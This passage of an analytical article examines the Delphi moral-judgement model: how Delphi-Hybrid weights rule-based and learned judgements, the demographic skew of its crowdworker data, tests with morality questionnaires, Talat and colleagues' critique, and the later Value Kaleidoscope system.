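This example simplifies the paper's calculation for "mass genocide for greater good". Suppose Delphi judges the original wording neutral (weight 3). That verdict conflicts with four negative judgements: one of a paraphrase (3), one of the part "mass genocide" (1) and two from rules (1 each).

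| Judgements kept | Weight kept | Conflicts removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four negative ones | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All five | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the neutral one | 3 | 4 | 7 |

No other combination scores more than 9, so the system drops the neutral judgement and the verdict is negative. A simple majority vote among all five would have given the same answer, but the weights can change the outcome in other cases.

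If Delphi had also judged the paraphrase neutral, and four rules had given negative judgements, keeping Delphi's two neutral judgements would score 6 + 8 = 14 and keeping the four rules would score 4 + 8 = 12. The verdict on genocide would then be neutral, even though the rules outnumber Delphi's judgements two to one. The rules are therefore votes with a low weight, not constraints in the ordinary sense. In the first example, much of the correction comes from Delphi's better answer to the paraphrase. Without that answer, keeping the negative judgements and keeping the neutral one would tie at 6.

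Engineering details also partly determine how many votes each principle gets. *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' description of their published code, notes that these details can lead one principle to produce several judgements. For example, "do not kill" can apply to the whole event and again to one of its parts.

### Results and costs

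The authors tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged demo queries that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority decided the correct answer. Delphi-Hybrid's two-way accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on these queries but 2.0% lower on a sample from Norm Bank.

If these are percentage points, as in the authors' test of changing contexts, Delphi-Hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when more than about a third of the queries resemble the difficult ones, and most everyday queries do not. But some errors are more serious than others, and a system that sometimes misjudges manners is better than one that sometimes accepts genocide. The choice of queries also somewhat favours Delphi-Hybrid, because the authors picked cases that Delphi found difficult, and a different system could do better on them partly by making different mistakes.

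A clearer advantage is that users can see which judgements the system used to reach a verdict and which it dropped. They can then correct a rule or change it to suit their own moral views. However, Delphi still gives no reasons for calling a paraphrase negative. The system also takes more work to build and maintain, because people have to write the rules, choose the morally significant words and set the weights. Errors by GPT-3 or COMET can affect the verdict too.

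When Delphi-Hybrid drops a judgement, the change applies only to that query, and the next one starts with the same model and rules. Revisions in Rawls's reflective equilibrium are lasting, so Jiang (2025) goes too far in *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment* by describing Delphi-Hybrid as completing the top-down part of Rawls's framework. The 2025 Delphi paper more cautiously calls the rules a proof of concept.

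Using rules also means that someone has to choose them, a problem that learning from cases was supposed to reduce. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's theory is not an endorsement and that other rules would work too. This is fair for a demonstration, but anyone who deployed such a system would have to defend a particular set. Gert's rules are mostly about harm, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that harm-based ethics doesn't cover the moral beliefs of all societies. It cites Richard Shweder, who found that people in India also gave moral weight to community and hierarchy, and to purity and cleanliness.

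## Criticism, cultural limits and the turn to pluralism

### Whose judgements Delphi learned

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 article that the judgements in Norm Bank come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They had no direct access to the workers and took the demographic figures from the papers that introduced each source. In Social Chemistry, 89% of the workers were white, at least 80% had some college education and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. In Moral Stories, 77% were white and nearly all lived in the United States.

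The group was also small. Social Chemistry, the source of most of Norm Bank, had 137 workers, who wrote an average of more than 2,000 rules of thumb each. Delphi may therefore have learned the habits of a few prolific writers as well as the views of a demographic group. Recruiting more people of the same background would reduce the influence of individuals but not the demographic skew. The backgrounds of the people who rated Delphi's test answers are unknown, because the authors did not ask about them.

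The 2025 article cites *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which examined whose views are reflected in datasets and models for judging social acceptability and detecting hate speech. These most closely matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least closely matched those of groups such as nonbinary people and non-native English speakers. Three of the study's five authors also worked on Delphi.

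The finding about nonbinary people is compatible with the human rights probe, where Delphi made no errors on gender. The probe tests what Delphi predicts about a group, while Santy and colleagues tested whether models' judgements match those of the group's members. A model's outputs can support equal rights for nonbinary people and still differ from their judgements about what is rude.

### Customs in other countries

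Delphi's answers match some foreign customs. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, and it probably learned the difference from the general text on which Google trained T5. But it also labels eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Delphi also judged kissing on the cheek acceptable in Qatar, an error reported in the 2022 revision by Jiang and colleagues but not in the 2025 article.

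A handful of examples can't show how often Delphi gets foreign customs wrong. The authors also took the correct answers from online etiquette guides, one of them for expatriates. It would be better to ask people in each country, though they would probably disagree among themselves too, for example between generations.

Jiang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that their method could adapt to different cultures. Researchers could train one model on judgements from a single country and another on judgements from the whole world, and compare the results. Society would then decide whether an application should follow universal or local standards. This is a reasonable plan, but it needs data from many countries, and Norm Bank has almost no such data.

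### Delphi's answers to morality questionnaires

Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır of the National Research Council Canada wanted to know which general principles Delphi had learned from its cases. They adapted three psychological questionnaires for *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* and put the questions to Delphi's public demo.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
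|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Shweder's three areas of moral concern | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Haidt's five moral foundations | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Two utilitarian ideas | Full agreement that everyone's welfare counts equally, none that harm is acceptable for a greater good |

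This resembles the moral outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. It also fits earlier research in which Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal than the US population, although none of Norm Bank's sources recorded political views.

The resemblance is weaker in the short stories that Fraser and colleagues tested next. Five of them describe disgusting acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog. People who think mainly in terms of autonomy and harm seldom condemn these acts, but Delphi condemned all five. It also judged 11 of 16 merely odd actions to be wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Delphi's negative class includes bad manners by design, but even under that definition, ketchup on a salad should be a matter of individual discretion.

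Delphi's answers on sacrificing one person to save others were mostly consistent. It rejected eight such cases, as well as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar, but approved of pulling a switch so that the streetcar would kill one worker instead of five. Many people make the same distinction, so this is not clearly a mistake, but it is inconsistent with Delphi's complete rejection of such harm in the questionnaire.

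The questionnaires are somewhat unreliable when applied to Delphi. In early trials, Delphi agreed with every statement in the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Fraser and colleagues therefore added mild negations, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. The low score for loyalty may partly reflect how Delphi handles words like "rarely". Delphi also scored very differently on similar statements. It scored 10 out of 10 on the statement that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but 3.5 when the reason was religious tradition. Fraser and colleagues used several wordings of each question to reduce this problem.

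They argue that inconsistency matters more in a machine than in a person, because a machine's judgements work like a policy. A widely used model repeats its inconsistencies for everyone who uses it, which is many more people than one inconsistent person affects.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

The most thorough criticism of the project came from six researchers in linguistics, computer science and related fields. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responded to the first preprint about a month after it appeared. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to all models that generate moral judgements, which the researchers called "unsafe at any accuracy". Both papers address the 2021 preprint, and Fraser and colleagues tested an early version of the demo, so none of this criticism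 covers the 2025 article.

The table gives four of the shorter objections, with the most relevant response or later change.

| Objection | Example or evidence | Response or later change |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank includes judgements that are not moral | Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy | The authors include social norms on purpose, but this doesn't justify including health advice |
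| Short texts leave out context | People resolve moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper | In 2022 the authors listed longer situations, images and sound as future work |
| The authors call their data diverse without evidence | The preprint uses the word 16 times but gives no demographics for its own annotators | The 2025 article concedes that the data represents a limited slice of the population |
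| Nearly all the authors are computer scientists | The preprint calls applying ethical theories to real situations "arbitrary and simplistic" | A philosopher and a cognitive scientist joined the later versions |

### Predictions that read as verdicts

The main objection is that Delphi can't be purely descriptive. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgement ranks some actions above others, so a machine that issues such judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. They accept that a collection like Norm Bank might help describe what a population believes, but its makers would have to show that it compares well with surveys and other social science methods.

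Jiang and colleagues replied in 2022 by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their moral views since 1981. The survey's organisers report common opinions without endorsing them, and Jiang's team argued that people can interpret Delphi's outputs in the same way.

The comparison mostly shows what Delphi lacks, since survey results include who answered and how many agreed, while Delphi returns a verdict such as "it's wrong" without either. Two observations in the same chapter of replies also help the critics: people tend to read intentions into text from a machine, and they are more likely to condemn an action if they believe most others avoid it. Even an accurate report of common opinion could therefore strengthen that opinion.

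Still, Talat and colleagues go too far when they write that providing ethical judgements is normative "regardless of context". A lawyer who predicts that a court will rule against a client is not condemning the client. If Delphi answered that about 70% of these crowdworkers would call an action rude, it would also be making a prediction. The problem is the form of the output and how people use it, and designers can change the form.

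### Averaging moral opinions

Talat and colleagues also object to treating average opinion as correct. They cite a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Moral judgements can't be checked against a measurement in this way, so an average often just reflects the status quo. For example, most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit these. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because the model's judgements are based on majority opinion but nobody has a way to object to them.

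In 2022 Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same example to argue that common opinion may lead towards objective moral truths, if there are any. They noted that many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out close to the right number.

Even when people guess the number of marbles in a jar, averaging their guesses cancels only errors that point in different directions. If the jar's shape makes everyone guess too low, the average will be too low as well. Averaging moral judgements likewise doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share, and the authors accept this when they argue for adding top-down rules.

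Talat and colleagues further argue that diverse data can't be a virtue in a model that issues verdicts, because people's judgements conflict and a moral framework that included all of them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues called this argument philosophically mistaken. They were right that conflicting inputs are not a problem in principle, since reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgements. However, a philosopher using that method gives a reason for dropping one of two conflicting judgements, while Delphi learns which answer is more common in similar cases. Jiang and colleagues conceded that Delphi does not resolve conflicts as reflective equilibrium requires.

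### Responsibility and alternatives

Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate, and that a model can neither take part in debate nor answer for its output. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but when Delphi produces a new one from thousands of old ones, no individual holds it and the workers have no control over it. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but they would struggle to use it if a moral prediction were hidden inside a larger system.

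The authors answered in 2022 that people, not algorithms, should decide whether and how to use Delphi's moral sense in automated decisions. They also supported regulation to prevent misuse. This answer works better when Delphi advises people than when it is a component of another system, which is the use they recommend. Teams that included some of Delphi's authors have already used it to steer agents in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. People affected by such a system might never learn that it used Delphi.

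Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, involve no moral reasoning. This is good advice for systems with a narrow purpose, but it is less helpful for chatbots, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, millions of people already use as decision aids. Such measures can't determine what a chatbot should reply when someone asks whether to lie to a friend.

### The authors' reply and conclusions in 2025

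The 2025 article discusses Talat and colleagues in only one passage, citing them for the view that the personal nature of morality makes teaching it to machines a "fool's errand". Jiang and colleagues answer with evidence that people's moral systems have much in common, including research on laws against homicide, cooperation in 60 societies, how children in seven societies develop a sense of fairness, and moral dilemmas in 42 countries. They conclude that it may be possible to teach AI systems moral universals.

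This argument misses much of the critique. Talat and colleagues describe ethics as a social and political process rather than a personal matter, and worldwide agreement about homicide doesn't settle who is responsible for a machine's verdict. The cited research also fits Norm Bank poorly, because it is about killing, fairness and cooperation, while much of Norm Bank is about manners, which vary more between countries. When Delphi calls something wrong, users can't tell whether most of humanity would agree or only the crowdworkers.

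The authors are more cautious about using Delphi. They write that it "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They leave it to theorists and society at large to decide whether a better system should ever give people direct ethical advice. They describe morality as "neither monolithic nor static" and call for data from a broader, ideally worldwide, population. They also want developers to keep consulting people from many cultures to identify needs and anticipate harms.

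They add that researchers have a responsibility to put concerns about societal risks ahead of research and deployment. By that standard, the 2021 demo was premature. According to Fraser and colleagues, the team clarified the demo's purpose and released updates to guard against racist and sexist answers only after users posted its mistakes on social media.

### What a single label leaves out

Abortion shows the problem with giving one answer to a disputed question. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of the demo answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while a later one answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer reflects the division among Americans in a 2021 poll, in which 59% thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal.

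Fraser and colleagues suspect that the cause is merging several annotations into one label. But most of Norm Bank's labels record what individual workers wrote, so the training data still contains some of their disagreement, much of which is lost when Delphi answers.

As Talat and colleagues explain, training a model of this type typically means minimising

−Σ log p(j | s)

where s is a situation, j is a person's judgement of it, and p(j | s) is the probability the model gives to that judgement. Suppose that 100 people judge the same action, and 60 call it rude while 40 call it okay. If p is the probability of "it's rude", the sum is −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. An ideal model would therefore learn the 60–40 split. But if it only shows its most probable answer, users see "it's rude", just as they would if all 100 people had agreed.

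Delphi's actual probabilities are probably less accurate than this, because Social Chemistry has only about three rules per situation. Even so, showing them would have been more informative than giving only a verdict. In 2022 the authors listed this kind of output, with confidence scores for several conflicting judgements, among their open questions.

Delphi's test scores are based on majority votes, which also hide disagreement among annotators. For Delphi-Hybrid, the authors separated queries on which all five annotators agreed from those on which they differed, but still scored the disputed queries against the majority vote.

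Fraser and colleagues point out that a machine can't determine what to do just from knowing that 70% of people approve of an action and 30% disapprove. These percentages also don't explain why people disagree.

### Value Kaleidoscope

A later project, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), tries to show the reasons behind such disagreements. Its model, Kaleido, lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation. Hwang is the third of the paper's 13 authors, seven of whom also worked on Delphi. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024.

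It starts from value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and need not reduce to one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can think that honesty and friendship both matter and still reject a society's approval of slavery. The 2025 Delphi article says that AI should be sensitive to both relativism and pluralism, without explaining how they differ.

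For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", Kaleido lists honesty as a reason against and the friend's well-being as a reason in favour. The full system works in three steps:

1. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for the situation.
2. It removes those that it rates as irrelevant and those that repeat others.
3. It estimates whether each remaining item supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

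Kaleido can also explain in a sentence how a value relates to the action. Unlike Delphi, it does not have to give an overall verdict, so users can weigh the considerations themselves and object to any of them. This partly answers the complaint that Delphi leaves no room for debate.

Kaleido's training data also comes partly from Delphi. Sorensen and colleagues selected 31,000 situations from 1.3 million queries to the Delphi demo and had GPT-4 produce 218,000 values, rights and duties for them. All three annotators approved 91% of a sample of these. People also preferred the lists from Kaleido's three largest versions to GPT-4's.

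But approving a list is easier than writing one, and crowdworkers suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. This could mean the lists were nearly complete or the workers had little reason to add anything. Some of Kaleido's answers are odd. It lists a "duty to express displeasure" in favour of honking ten times at another driver. It also counts law-abiding behaviour against driving at "the maximum speed of the road", although driving at the speed limit is legal.

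Delphi learned from a small group of American crowdworkers, while Kaleido learned from GPT-4, a commercial model whose values are harder to trace to anyone. To look for bias, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the values listed for 100 situations, and found no significant differences between demographic groups. This is a better check than any in the Delphi paper, though a study of this size could miss differences involving small groups.

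Listing several values would not by itself correct Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India. A model can identify that respect for other people is at stake only if it has learned the custom, and that requires data from people who follow it.
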